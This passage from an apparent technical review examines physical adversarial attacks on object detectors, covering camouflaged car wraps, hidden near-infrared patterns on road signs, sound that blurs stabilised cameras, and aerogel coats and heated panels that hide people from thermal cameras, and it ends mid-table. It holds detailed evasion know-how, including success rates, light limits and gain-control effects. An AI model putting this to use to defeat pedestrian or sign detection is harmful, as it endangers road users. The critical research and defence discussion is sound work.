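Even YOLOv5, the worst affected, found the wrapped car in 83% of the images. SSD and Faster R-CNN missed it less often than the plain car. Di and colleagues suggest that the week between the two sessions may partly explain this, since the light and camera positions differed. If so, a shift of about three percentage points can arise without any camouflage effect, and the results for YOLO11 and RT-DETR are weak evidence of one. The 13-point increase in YOLOv5's miss rate is harder to dismiss. It also fits the pattern's history, because YOLOv5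 is the closest of the six detectors to the one that Cai's group had attacked.

Di and colleagues describe no test with an ordinary, non-adversarial wrap, so it is unclear whether the optimisation caused that increase. Even random bright blotches might make a detector miss a car more often, because the car would look unusual. With Shrestha's simulated roof decals, an unoptimised decal accounted for most of the apparent effect.

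The comparison with simulation is the most useful part of the preprint. For three detectors, it gives the share of cars missed without and with the camouflage in each setting:

| Setting | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital simulation | 29% → 60% | 29% → 63% | 13% → 63% |
| Scale model | 32% → 20% | 40% → 47% | 33% → 63% |
| Real car | 4% → 17% | 5% → 11% | 0% → 3% |

On the real car, the increase in missed detections was 57% smaller than in simulation for YOLOv5, 83% smaller for YOLOv8 and 95% smaller for RT-DETR. The scale-model results don't all fall between the two, although Di and colleagues describe a progressive decline. YOLOv5 missed the camouflaged scale model less often than the plain one, but the share of its boxes that were correct fell from 97% to 45%. The pattern seems to have produced many false boxes instead of hiding the scale model.

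Di and colleagues blame the decline on damage to the pattern during transfer and enlargement, on changing light and reflections, and on detectors that may rely on a car's shape more than its texture. All of these are plausible, but the experiment changed them together. Plain cars were also easier to detect in the real photographs. YOLOv5 missed 29% of them in the simulation and only 4% in the car park. When a detector gives the plain car a high confidence score, camouflage can lower that score without preventing detection. In one of their examples, it lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.74, still far above the threshold of 0.25.

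They took another 200 photographs of the wrapped car between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5 missed the car in 7.6% of these and Faster R-CNN in 0.5%. They conclude that dim light weakens the camouflage by hiding its fine detail, but they give no evening figures for the plain car. Faster R-CNN had missed 13.6% of the plain cars by day, so the evening photographs may simply have been easier for it.

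### The view from above

Di and colleagues also flew a small drone over the car and took 26 pictures. They show examples in which one detector labelled the car a snowboard, two a mobile phone and another a bottle. They argue that the camouflage works better from above because the camera sees mostly patterned surfaces, with the wheels and grille out of sight. But they give no success rate for these pictures and no results for the plain car from the same height. Detectors trained on everyday photographs may also have trouble recognising an ordinary car from directly overhead.

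Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tested physical patches against overhead detectors in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. Overhead attacks are harder than Di's low drone flight suggests, because a patch covers fewer pixels when the camera is higher. At the 5.6 centimetres per pixel that Shrestha's group assumed for an aircraft, a 0.4-metre patch is 7 pixels wide. In a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel, the patch is little more than one pixel wide, and an entire car roof covers about 20 pixels in total. An attacker could still change the roof's overall colour, but the satellite would not record a detailed pattern on it.

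A camera looking straight down sees roofs at nearly the same tilt, which makes the viewing angle more predictable. The vehicle can still face in any direction, so the attacker has to include all rotations in the optimisation.

### Near-infrared light on road signs

A printed patch stays in place, so anyone can photograph it or peel it off. Projected light disappears when the attacker turns it off, but an ordinary projector is obvious to anyone nearby. Near-infrared light avoids that problem because many camera sensors detect it even though people can't see it.

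Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, used a hidden lamp to project a pattern of coarse squares onto traffic signs. The lamp's light passes through a transparent sheet on which the squares are printed in black. Where it reaches the sign, the camera records a colour shifted mainly towards red, and where a square blocks it, the sign keeps its normal colour. They model each colour channel c of a lit point as

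recorded value = V(c) + ρ(c) · V(red),

where V is the value without the lamp. The factor ρ(c) describes how strongly the lamp affects that channel, and they measured it under different levels of ordinary light. It shrinks as the surroundings get brighter, because a lamp of fixed power adds proportionally less.

They then search for a pattern by moving squares at random and keeping each change that brings the classifier closer to the wrong answer. The search needs only the classifier's output scores. They use large squares so that the pattern still works when the sign is small in the image. With 16 squares across the sign, each square is still about one pixel wide when the sign is 18 pixels wide, roughly the smallest size at which their classifier could read it.

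Ambient light sets the main physical limit. On stored photographs of German signs with simulated infrared light, the success rates were as follows:

| Ambient light on the sign | Speed limit read as the highest limit | Stop sign read as a speed limit | Any wrong label | Sign hidden from YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 99.9% | 76.4% | 95.1% | 100% |
| 2,000 lux | 99.6% | 69.2% | 93.6% | 100% |
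| 3,000 lux | 95.9% | 57.2% | 89.0% | 99.2% |
| 4,000 lux | 62.7% | 15.1% | 67.9% | 95.4% |
| 5,000 lux | 10.4% | 1.3% | 28.6% | 84.5% |

The figures for hiding attacks come from a different set of photographs. Light levels are about 1,000 lux on a heavily overcast day and 10,000 lux or more in full daylight, so most of these attacks would fail in good weather.

Zimmer and colleagues ran their physical tests at about 1,000 lux, with ten patterns for each kind of attack. Indoors, all ten worked for every kind of attack from the standard camera position. Outdoors, eight to ten did. The classifier still read the sign correctly when the lamp shone on it without a pattern, so the errors came from the pattern rather than the extra light.

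For the attack that raises a speed limit, the researchers placed the camera 4 to 9 metres from the sign and 1.5 to 2.5 metres to the side. With the camera 2 metres to the side, all ten patterns worked at every distance. At 1.5 metres to the side, only six to nine worked from 6 metres onwards, because the lamp's reflection on the sign became more prominent. Only five worked at a distance of 5 metres and 2.5 metres to the side, where the viewing angle, about 27°, was one of the steepest. The attack that hides the sign from a detector worked with all ten patterns at 7 and 8 metres, and with seven to ten at 9 metres.

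In drive-by tests starting 30 metres from the sign, the attacks succeeded in 80 to 99% of frames at 10 km/h and 84 to 98% at 30 km/h, depending on the attack. These are strong results for a physical attack, and success over so many successive frames makes it harder for a system that tracks signs over time to filter out the error. But the tests went no faster than a car on a residential street, and each drive produced many nearly identical frames, so the percentages rest on fewer independent trials than they seem to.

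In simulation, patterns computed on one sign classifier transferred to a different one 56 to 77% of the time, compared with a success rate above 95% on the original.

A filter that blocks near infrared in front of the image sensor would prevent the attack, and most consumer cameras have one. Zimmer and colleagues argue that many car makers leave it out because it makes cameras less sensitive at night. They tested the attack on two cameras without the filter, using models trained on public data rather than a production car's recognition system. They reported the problem to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi.

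For cameras without a filter, one proposed defence is a detector that counts the regions in an image of a sign. A general-purpose segmentation model divides the sign into regions, and the projected squares create many more of them than a normal sign has. If the count is above a threshold, the system treats the image as an attack. On photographs taken from fixed positions, the detector missed about 2% of attacked signs and raised no false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found and the share of alarms that are correct, was 99%.

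From the moving car, about a quarter of the attacked images escaped detection and the F1 score fell to 85%. A detector that raised the alarm for every image would have scored 83%, because attacked images made up 71% of that test set. The low false alarm rate, about 3% of normal signs, is better evidence for the method. Zimmer and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the same photographs they tested on. The best threshold was 22 regions for the fixed positions but 9 for the moving car, where the signs were often smaller. A working system would have to adjust the threshold to the size of the sign.

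### Sound that disturbs the camera

Sound can also spoil a picture by disturbing the camera's motion sensors, lens or mount. Light still forms the image, unlike in sonar.

Many phone cameras use motion sensors to measure hand shake and shift the lens or the chip to compensate. Sound at such a sensor's resonant frequency can make it register movement that isn't happening, and the camera blurs the picture by compensating for it. Zhu and colleagues designed a patch that a detector handles normally in a sharp picture but misreads in a blurred one. An attacker could leave the patch by the road and use sound to activate it for one particular car.

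They model the blur as the average of many copies of the sharp picture, shifted along a line by different amounts. The length and direction of the line describe the blur. The optimisation then looks for the patch that minimises

E[ L(on) + λ · L(off) ],

plus penalties that keep the pattern smooth and make it resemble a chosen picture. L(on) is small when the attack works under the intended blur, and L(off) is small when the detector behaves normally in sharp pictures or under other kinds of blur. λ sets the balance between them. The attacker does not need to tamper with the model. This distinguishes the patch from a backdoor, which someone plants during training. Drenkow and colleagues built one of those as well, in a detector that labelled a person "teddy bear" whenever a bull's-eye pattern appeared with them.

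On stored images with simulated blur, the patches hid objects in 88% of cases and made the detector report nonexistent ones in 92%. An attack counted as successful only if it worked in the blurred picture and the detector behaved normally in the sharp one. For the physical tests, Zhu and colleagues mounted a phone on a small self-driving vehicle and drove it along closed roads towards a patch, usually with the sound source right next to the phone. One type of patch went on a real stop sign to hide it from the detector. The other was a board 60 centimetres wide that the detector was meant to identify as a stop sign.

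In the best run of 150 consecutive frames, the first type hid the sign in every frame, and the second produced a false sign in 86%, averaged over three detectors. On detectors other than those the researchers had designed the patches for, the figures were 98% and 64%. A drive at walking pace gave about 300 frames, so counting only the best 150 gives higher figures than averaging over the whole drive would. The measure is still relevant because a car may react to a few seconds of consistent errors.

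The explanation is convincing because neither the patch nor the blur had much effect alone in the control tests. Blur without a patch hid the stop sign in 3.3% of frames in the best run. The patch without the sound, tested at several driving speeds, caused the error in 0.6% of frames for the hiding type and 1.1% for the other type.

The attack's physical limit is the range of the sound. With a loudspeaker array at the roadside, the hiding patch worked in all of the best 50 frames up to 6 metres and in 70% at 7 metres. The success rate of the patch that creates a false sign fell from 98% at 5 metres to 74% at 6 and 48% at 7. Because sound spreads out, its intensity at 7 metres is about half that at 5. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 6 metres in 0.4 seconds, or about 13 frames of ordinary video, but the researchers tested the attack only at speeds up to 15 km/h. They also achieved good results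 with the sound source in a car one metre behind, which requires very close driving, and with it fixed next to the camera, which requires access to the vehicle.

The attacker must also know the camera model, because the two phones tested, both with image stabilisation, resonated at different frequencies. Zhu and colleagues note that they tested detectors, not the braking or steering of a complete vehicle.

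In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested whether sound could disturb a camera with no stabilisation. They used much lower frequencies, which lose less energy in air and bend more easily around obstacles. They fixed a webcam rigidly to a loudspeaker and filmed 100 photographs on a monitor while the loudspeaker played steady tones. They then ran the YOLO11 detector on the recordings.

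In two narrow frequency bands, the detection rate fell by nearly 10% compared with silence, and the detector's average confidence fell by more than 7%. The researchers think that the camera's housing resonates at those frequencies and that its lightweight autofocus lens is probably easy to shake. In some pictures the detector missed objects, and in others it reported a person where there was only road. The method used no patch and gave no control over which mistake the detector made, so it is closer to jamming than to an optimised attack.

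Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues define "detection rate" as the share of the detector's boxes that reach a confidence of 0.5. An object that disappears produces no box, so the measure may understate the number of lost objects. A bigger problem is that the loudspeaker shook the webcam through solid contact. A distant attacker would have to shake it through the air, and far less of the energy would reach the camera. The researchers suggest that low frequencies could make long-range attacks possible, but they tested only one webcam and did not test at a distance.

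## What a thermal camera measures and what can alter it

A thermal camera mostly records radiation that objects emit rather than light they reflect, so a printed pattern that fools an ordinary camera may not appear in a thermal image. Most thermal cameras work in either the mid-wave band, at about 3–5 micrometres, or the long-wave band, at about 8–14 micrometres. A surface at 305 K (32 °C) emits most strongly at about 9.5 micrometres, in the long-wave band, while an exhaust pipe at 700 K peaks at about 4 micrometres, in the mid-wave band.

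### Emitted and reflected radiation

A perfect emitter at absolute temperature T gives off σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. Real surfaces emit less, and the fraction they reach is their emissivity, ε. An opaque surface also reflects some of the radiation arriving from its surroundings. As Sova and Kolaříková (2025), in *Thermography Equation*, explain, the reflected share is 1 − ε, so a poor emitter is a good infrared mirror. Each square metre therefore sends out

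M = εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σT₀⁴,

where T₀ is the temperature of the surroundings it reflects.

Take a surface at 305 K with an emissivity of 0.9, reflecting surroundings at 280 K. It emits 441.6 W/m² and reflects 34.9, which makes 476.5 in total. A perfect emitter would give off that much at 302.8 K, so this is the surface's apparent temperature, about two degrees below the real one. With an emissivity of 0.1, typical of bare metal, the same surface would look far colder:

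| Temperature of the reflected surroundings | Apparent temperature, emissivity 0.9 | Apparent temperature, emissivity 0.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 304.5 K | 300.5 K | 4 K |
| 280 K | 302.8 K | 282.8 K | 20 K |
| 240 K | 300.2 K | 249.1 K | 51 K |

The bottom row is roughly what a cold, clear sky might give. A strip of foil on a warm vehicle could stand out strongly if it reflects such a sky, but hardly at all in a garage whose walls are nearly as warm as the vehicle.

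These figures use the radiation at all wavelengths. A real camera adds up only what arrives in its own band:

signal ∝ ∫ s(λ) [ ε(λ) L(λ, T) + (1 − ε(λ)) L(λ, T₀) ] dλ.

Here s(λ) is the combined response of the lens and sensor at wavelength λ. L is Planck's law for a perfect emitter, L(λ, T) = (2hc²/λ⁵) / (exp(hc/λkT) − 1), where h is Planck's constant, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant. Pan, Mo and colleagues (2025) give the same kind of integral for the emitted part in *Interference Factors and Compensation Methods when Using Infrared Thermography for Temperature Measurement*.

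The choice of band makes little difference to the apparent temperature of the surface with emissivity 0.9, which is 302.8 K at a wavelength of 10 micrometres and 303.3 K at 4 micrometres. The bands differ more in how steeply the signal rises with temperature. Near 300 K, one degree of warming increases the signal by about 1.6% at 10 micrometres and 4% at 4 micrometres. During the day, a mid-wave camera also records some reflected sunlight.

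### Why a colour pattern can disappear

Pigments give a surface its colour by reflecting some visible wavelengths more than others. At a wavelength of 10 micrometres, most paints, fabrics and plastics emit well whatever their colour, and so does human skin. For *The effect of constitutive pigmentation on the measured emissivity of human skin* (2020), Charlton, Stanley and colleagues stuck electrical tape of known emissivity to the arms of 65 volunteers and compared tape and skin in thermal images. The skin's average emissivity was 0.972, with no significant difference between skin colours.

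The study had only one volunteer in the darkest group, and the room was at 28–30 °C. When the surroundings are nearly as warm as the skin, a difference of 0.01 in emissivity shifts the apparent temperature by only a few hundredths of a degree, so the method could easily miss small differences. Even if they exist, differences that small would give an attacker's pattern almost no contrast. The tape would also nearly vanish from a thermal image, because it had an emissivity of 0.96 and took on the temperature of the skin.

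Fabric has a lower emissivity than skin. *Dynamic Infrared Thermographic Evaluation of Facial Thermal Response During Face Mask Wearing* gives a value of about 0.88 for common mask textiles and notes that some fabrics let part of the infrared radiation through.

Sunshine can make a colour pattern reappear in a thermal image. Suppose sunlight delivers 500 W/m² to a board with black squares that absorb 90% of it and white squares that absorb 30%, so the black squares absorb 300 W/m² more. If a breeze and radiation together carry away 20 W/m² for each degree above the air temperature, the black squares settle about 15 degrees warmer than the white ones. A thermal camera would then record the pattern clearly, though it could fade when a cloud blocked the sun.

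Even a pattern that does appear in a thermal image can carry less information than a colour pattern, because each point has one value instead of three. Thermal sensors also have fewer pixels. *Infrared Thermography in Wound Care, Surgery, and Sports Medicine* gives resolutions of 60 × 80 or 120 × 160 pixels for ordinary medical models and 640 × 480 for better ones. A camera 160 pixels wide with a 55° view has a focal length of about 154 pixels, so a square 4 centimetres wide appears about six pixels wide from 1 metre away and about one pixel wide from 5 metres. Scattering in the lens blurs small features further by moving some of their radiation into neighbouring pixels.

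In *AdvDisplay*, Li, Wan and colleagues used a camera of 160 × 120 pixels to film a volunteer holding a panel of heated and cooled squares, each 4 centimetres wide. The attack success rate fell by 54.5 percentage points, to about 42%, as the distance increased from 1 to 5 metres. Li's group attributes the fall to the camera's low resolution.

### Four properties an attacker can change

The most direct option is to change the surface temperature with heaters, coolers or packs prepared in advance. Li's panel can hold each square at any temperature between 20 and 50 °C, which gives a continuous range of grey levels. But heaters and coolers need power and careful control, which *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) considers an obstacle to long-term use. Packs gradually return to air temperature.

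Insulation needs no power, but it works only on a source of heat, such as a warm body or engine. It slows the flow of heat outward, so the outer surface stays closer to air temperature. As an indication of the heat involved, a laboratory heater that simulated skin in *Warming up human body by nanoporous metallized polyethylene textile* needed 73 W/m² to stay at 33 °C in air at 25 °C, or about 9 W/m² for each degree above air temperature.

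If the skin stays at 33 °C, an insulating layer with the same thermal resistance as the step from its outer surface to the air would cut that surface's excess over air temperature from eight degrees to four. Tripling the layer's resistance would still leave two degrees. Removing the last degree or two takes ever thicker insulation, and the trapped heat has to escape somewhere. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *Infrared Invisible Clothing* that insulation and cooling usually can't hide a person completely, partly because people breathe out warm air.

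Differences in emissivity can also provide contrast without power. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *AdvDyn* that patterns made from materials of different emissivity have sharper edges than heated ones, though passive materials offer only two or three levels of brightness. Some newer materials change emissivity, but not temperature, when a voltage is applied. Zhu's group preferred to control temperature because radiation rises so steeply with it, but a change in emissivity can have a larger effect. Cooling a surface from 305 to 285 K cuts its total emission by about a quarter, while swapping paint for bare metal can cut it by nearly nine tenths. The drawback of bare metal is that it reflects radiation from its surroundings, which replaces the missing emission.

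That reflection changes as the target moves, and emissivity varies with roughness, oxidation and viewing angle. For accurate temperature measurements, Pan's group advises keeping the camera within 30° of perpendicular when emissivity is below 0.9, and correcting the emissivity beyond 45°. Viewing angle often has a milder effect on an image. Das, Matthies and Daftry (2020), in *Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras*, cite measurements in which the emissivity of nearly all practical surfaces stayed almost constant up to at least 45°. *Personal Thermal Management by Radiative Cooling and Heating* puts the limit for most materials at about 60°.

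The attacker can also change the shape, position and angle of each piece of material. When the material offers only two brightness levels, the design consists mostly of the pieces' outlines and positions. Tilting a shiny surface changes what it reflects, for instance from warm ground to cold sky. But a panel has to fit the person or vehicle, the uncovered parts keep their normal outline, and a distant camera blurs out small corners and gaps.

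### How heat spreads and escapes

A temperature pattern starts to blur as soon as it exists, because heat flows from warm areas to cool ones. The distance it spreads in time t is roughly

ℓ = √(αt),

where α is the thermal diffusivity, a measure of how quickly a material evens out temperature differences. For rubber, many plastics and skin, α is about 10⁻⁷ m²/s. Heat then spreads about 2.5 millimetres in a minute, 8 millimetres in ten minutes and 19 millimetres in an hour. A warm square 4 centimetres wide still has a distinct centre after ten minutes, but a pattern of one-centimetre squares has largely merged. In aluminium, with a diffusivity about a thousand times higher, heat would travel some 25 centimetres in ten minutes.

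If a heater stays on, the blur stops growing once the surface loses heat to the air as fast as heat spreads sideways. Its width is then about √(kd/h), where k is the material's conductivity, d its thickness and h the heat loss per square metre per degree. For a plastic sheet 2 millimetres thick, with a conductivity of 0.2 W/mK and the heat loss of 9 W/m² per degree measured above, the width is about 7 millimetres.

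To limit the spread of heat, Li and colleagues put insulation between neighbouring cells and penalised temperature differences between them when designing the pattern. The penalty has the same form as the total variation of a printed patch, with temperatures in place of colours. In their calculations, the penalty reduced heat transfer between cells by more than half, and the attack success rate on stored images fell only from 59.6% to 56.7%.

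Heat also escapes to the air. A layer 5 millimetres thick that stores 2 million joules per cubic metre per degree holds 10,000 joules per square metre for each degree it is warmer than the air. If it loses 9 W/m² per degree, about 63% of the temperature difference is gone after 19 minutes. Cold packs drift towards ambient temperature as much as warm ones do, so a pattern that starts with strong contrast can fade during a single outing.

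Wind makes a surface lose heat faster. Near room temperature, a surface loses about 9 W/m² for each degree it is warmer than its surroundings, about 6 through radiation and the rest to moving air. If a breeze raises the loss to air from 3 to 12, the total doubles to 18. A surface fed by a constant 73 W/m² of body heat would then be 4 degrees warmer than the air instead of 8. Body heat also varies with exertion and the amount of clothing. An attacker who designs a pattern for someone standing indoors can't count on the same contrast when that person walks outside.

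Li's group put the power needed to hold the temperatures steady at 268 W for a panel of 81 cells, about 36 centimetres square. Penalising temperatures far from that of the surroundings reduced this to 196 W, which would still empty a 100-watt-hour laptop battery in about half an hour. It also lowered the attack success rate further, from 56.7% to 48.2%. The group describes the combined loss from both penalties as insignificant, but more than 11 percentage points is substantial.

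The panel needs about 20 times as much power per square metre as the simulated skin. The comparison is rough because the panel has to cool some cells and warm others, and because its cells leak heat from one face to the other.

### From radiation to grey levels

Air absorbs some of the radiation on its way to the camera and adds some of its own. If the air transmits a share τ, the signal becomes

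τ [ εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σT₀⁴ ] + (1 − τ)σTₐ⁴,

where Tₐ is the air temperature. The last term is the same for every part of a small pattern, so it lightens or darkens the whole pattern evenly. The contrast shrinks in proportion to τ. With 80% transmission, an apparent difference of 4 degrees becomes about 3.2.

The air between an object and the camera absorbs more infrared radiation over longer distances. If it transmits 80% at one wavelength over a kilometre, it transmits 99.8% over 10 metres, so absorption hardly affects tests on people a few metres away. The loss also varies with wavelength, as *Absorption-Based, Passive Range Imaging from Hyperspectral Thermal Measurements* (2023) sets out. Carbon dioxide absorbs strongly at 4.3 micrometres, inside the mid-wave band, and the loss from water vapour varies with the weather.

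A thermal camera's own radiation adds to the signal it measures. *Dual Band Thermal Videography* (2025) includes in its signal model the radiation emitted by the lens and the camera's interior, as well as the camera's heat reflected back by its optics.

In an uncooled camera, the radiation falls on a grid of tiny resistors called microbolometers. Each warms slightly, its electrical resistance changes, and a circuit converts the change into a number. The camera's sensitivity is usually given as the temperature difference that produces a signal as large as the noise. For the camera in Zhu's clothing tests, this difference was less than 0.04 degrees. A good sensor can therefore easily detect an apparent difference of half a degree, and the two degrees that heavy insulation left in the earlier example would be obvious.

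No two resistors respond in quite the same way. *Simultaneous temperature estimation and nonuniformity correction from multiple frames* (2023) notes that resistance also shifts with the surrounding temperature in low-cost cameras. Without correction, the picture has streaks and uneven brightness. Non-uniformity correction estimates an offset, and sometimes a gain, for each pixel to reduce both.

Cameras for vehicles commonly repeat the correction every 2 to 5 minutes, according to *The Heat is On*, a paper by Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026. They found that the correction can treat a hot object's heat signal as sensor error. If the object then leaves the view, the camera keeps subtracting that signal, which leaves a dark mark in the image until the next correction.

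Automatic gain control has a larger effect on most patterns. The sensor produces thousands of brightness values, but the picture passed to a detector usually has only 256 grey levels. In the model used by Das and colleagues, the camera scales each frame between its darkest and brightest points:

g = 255 · (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min),

where I is the sensor's response at a pixel and g its grey level. Consider a pattern whose dark cells appear to be at 300 K and light cells at 304 K, and treat the response as proportional to temperature. If something much hotter comes into view, the grey levels change although the pattern doesn't:

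| Range of apparent temperatures in view | Dark cells | Light cells | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 to 310 K | 128 | 179 | 51 levels |
| 290 to 370 K | 32 | 45 | 13 levels |

The pattern becomes darker and loses three quarters of its contrast. Fainter details may disappear, because each grey level now covers about 0.3 degrees instead of 0.08.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues measured this effect with a real camera. When a strong heat source came into view, a pedestrian's pixel intensity fell by up to 91%, and the drop was the same wherever the pedestrian stood. The formula above fitted their measurements when multiplied by 0.83.

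Many cameras use a more elaborate method than simple scaling, giving extra grey levels to the most common brightness values. This method can reportedly still behave like simple scaling in scenes with widely varied temperatures. At one typical setting, 19 to 61% of images in three public thermal collections met the condition for this behaviour.

Attackers can allow for some of this variation. Zhu and colleagues randomly changed the brightness and contrast of their pattern during the EOT stage. Li's group instead took 1,000 images of a cell as it warmed from 20 to 50 °C and fitted a curve that converts temperature into pixel value, with a typical error of 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. But unless the camera's temperature range is fixed, such a curve holds only for scenes with similar highest and lowest temperatures. A hot engine or a strip of cold sky at the edge of the frame would change it.

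## Thermal attacks that have been built and tested

Researchers have hidden people from thermal detectors with light bulbs, insulated clothing, cold patches and an electrically controlled panel, and have hidden cars with metal film. Each design uses features that a thermal camera records well, such as the position and outline of a warm or cold area, instead of fine detail. The designs from 2021 to 2024 are now mostly of historical interest because newer detectors have replaced the ones they fooled, but the designs of 2025 and 2026 build on them.

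Half of these designs come from one group at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The group's lead author, Xiaopei Zhu, is a different person from the Zhu who co-wrote *TPatch*.

### Bulbs as heat sources

In 2021, Zhu's group published the first physical attack on a thermal person detector. The attacker carried a board fitted with small lit bulbs. In a thermal image, a warm bulb appears as a bright spot that fades towards its edges, and the group modelled it as a two-dimensional Gaussian:

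g(x, y) = A · exp( −[(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²] / 2σ² ).

Here (x₀, y₀) is the bulb's position in the image, A is the brightness it adds at the centre and σ sets the width of the spot. If all the bulbs are alike, they share the same A and σ, and the attacker only has to choose their positions. The model suits thermal imaging because a Gaussian spot has no sharp edges that spreading heat or a coarse sensor would blur.

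The board needed power, and anyone nearby could see the bulbs. It also worked from only one side, usually the front, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledged a year later. Wei, Yu and Huang add in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) that bulbs are a poor choice for concealing heat because they produce more of it.

### Insulation with aerogel

The group's next design, in 2022, was clothing with pieces of aerogel attached, a light, porous solid that insulates so well that the areas it covers look dark in a thermal image. The clothing is divided into square cells, each either insulated or not, in a pattern that resembles a QR code. This gives the attacker fewer options than a printed pattern, but aerogel can reproduce it well.

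A camera sees only part of a garment at a time. Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated a small pattern across the fabric and optimised it on randomly cropped, warped pieces, so that any visible part would have some effect.

In the main test, five volunteers wore each of four garments and turned on the spot 3, 5 and 7 metres from the camera. The adversarial clothing lowered the average precision of YOLOv3 by 64.6%. Clothing with a random pattern lowered it by 28.3%, fully insulated clothing by 22.8% and ordinary clothing by 4.0%. Fully insulated clothing blocks the most heat but worked less well than the random pattern, probably because a uniformly dark torso still looks like part of a person, while a pattern breaks up the shape.

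The arrangement of the aerogel also mattered more than the amount. In tests on stored images, the pattern reduced average precision by 89.2% when 52% of it was insulated, and by 87.2% when 44% was.

Wei and colleagues simplified the idea in 2023. Their aerogel patches all look equally dark to the camera, so the attacker chooses only their outline and position. The program starts with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel on the person. Penalties then push these values towards "covered" or "not covered", keep the covered area small and favour pixels whose neighbours are also covered. Scattered dots gradually merge into a shape that someone could cut out. On stored images, these penalties reduced the attack success rate only from 100% to 93.6%, and the resulting patch takes half an hour to make.

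Both shape and position mattered. The optimised shapes succeeded 60% of the time in random positions, and other shapes succeeded 54% of the time in the optimised positions. Wei and colleagues also report a rate of 0% when neither was optimised, but they describe no test of random shapes in random positions. That figure may be the result without a patch, which would be zero by definition because they used only images in which the detector had found the person.

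In the physical tests, YOLOv3 missed a person standing indoors and facing a camera 4 metres away in 94.7% of frames. The miss rate was 83.4% when the person turned by 30°, 77.3% at 6 metres, 76.7% when seated and 87.7% outdoors. Each figure comes from about 200 frames of a single 20-second video, and the tests did not include a randomly shaped patch for comparison. The researchers also hid a vehicle, which was a model car according to Zhu's group, from an aerial-image detector in 696 of 750 frames, with the camera about two metres away.

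### Clothing designed on a three-dimensional model

The 2022 clothing began as a flat pattern that a tailor turned into a garment, so the simulation never included the garment's real shape. For a new design, published in August 2026 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, the Tsinghua group modelled the person and the coat in three dimensions.

Researchers photographed real people and clothes with a thermal camera and laid the pictures over the surfaces of 3D models. The coat had four versions, for day and night, indoors and outdoors. During optimisation, the program dressed the model, viewed it from a random direction at a simulated distance of 2.5 to 5 metres and pasted it into thermal street scenes.

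The attack uses identical squares of aerogel, and the design lists three numbers for each:

z = { (xᵢ, yᵢ, αᵢ) }, with i = 1, …, N,

where xᵢ and yᵢ give the square's position on the coat and αᵢ its rotation. With 36 squares, the program has only 108 numbers to choose, and the camera can easily record squares of this kind. The renderer is differentiable, so the program can adjust all the numbers by following gradients. It shifts and turns the squares slightly at random, because real ones will move with the fabric, and varies their brightness to imitate changes in temperature.

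The larger part of the loss is the highest object score among the boxes that sufficiently overlap the modelled person, so other people in the street scene do not affect the result. The smaller part spreads the squares out so they overlap less.

In simulation, the success rate rose from 22% with six squares of insulation to 86% with 36, then fell to 84% with 60.

The squares go inside the coat, so it looks ordinary to people. The pattern still shows in infrared, probably mainly because insulation keeps the fabric over each square cooler. Zhu's group attributes this to infrared's "penetrating ability", and some radiation may well pass through thin fabric.

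The group recruited eight volunteers and recorded 100 videos, half of them indoors. The volunteers turned on the spot at 3, 5 or 7 metres, and the same people wore all three kinds of clothing in the same positions. This gave 2,000 images for each kind. The target was YOLOv9, which counted as having found a person only if its score reached 0.7. These were the attack success rates:

| Clothing | Simulation | Real, indoors | Real, outdoors |
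|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.65% | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Randomly placed squares | 38.19% | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Optimised squares | 86.38% | 80.11% | 76.85% |

Randomly placed squares raised the rate above that for ordinary clothing by 19 percentage points indoors and 15 outdoors. Optimising the layout added another 54 points in both settings, about three quarters of the total effect. This is much stronger evidence for optimisation than Shrestha's simulated roof decals provided, because an unoptimised decal produced most of the effect there. However, the control was a single random layout, and another might have done better or worse.

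The design was also almost as effective in physical tests as in simulation, unlike the printed vehicle camouflage that Di and colleagues tested. The coarse squares and the use of a model made from real thermal photographs probably both helped.

The threshold of 0.7 makes the attack look stronger than a lower one would. A person with a score of 0.6 counts as hidden here but would have counted as detected in Di's test, which used a threshold of 0.25. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 in simulation, and the optimised clothing evaded detection much more often than both controls at all of them. But they give physical results only for 0.7.

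At 5 metres, the success rate stayed above 77% at all 11 angles tested around the body. It was lowest at the sides, where the coat has less room for squares. When volunteers faced the camera, the rate stayed above 78% from 3 to 8 metres, then fell quickly. The 2022 clothing had begun to fail at about 7 metres. A range of 8 metres may be enough to evade a camera over a doorway, but a driver-assistance system must detect pedestrians much farther away. As with printed patches, these distances also depend on the camera's lens.

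The success rate varied little with weather (78% in sunshine, 76% under cloud and 75% in fog) or location (75% to 77% across a city road, a hillside and a riverside). For these tests, the researchers give success rates only for the adversarial clothing. Heat may be a bigger problem. Zhu's group notes that above about 30 °C the aerogel is nearly as warm as the body, so the pattern fades. The group suggests this as one reason for the lower success rate outdoors, but does not break down the results by temperature.

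The clothing's success rate fell only from 83% to 78% over five hours. This is physically plausible because insulation, unlike a cold pack, does not rely on stored cold that runs out.

Posture mattered more. The simulated person stood with arms hanging, and volunteers in that pose escaped detection 81% of the time. Crossing their arms covered much of the front pattern and cut the rate to 61%, or to 56% when they sat.

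The attack was also much weaker on detectors other than YOLOv9. The researchers made a second coat with a layout optimised against three detectors at once: YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, a detector based on the transformer design. They then tested both coats on detectors that had played no part in either design:

| Detector | Coat designed on YOLOv9 alone | Coat designed on three detectors |
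|---|---|---|
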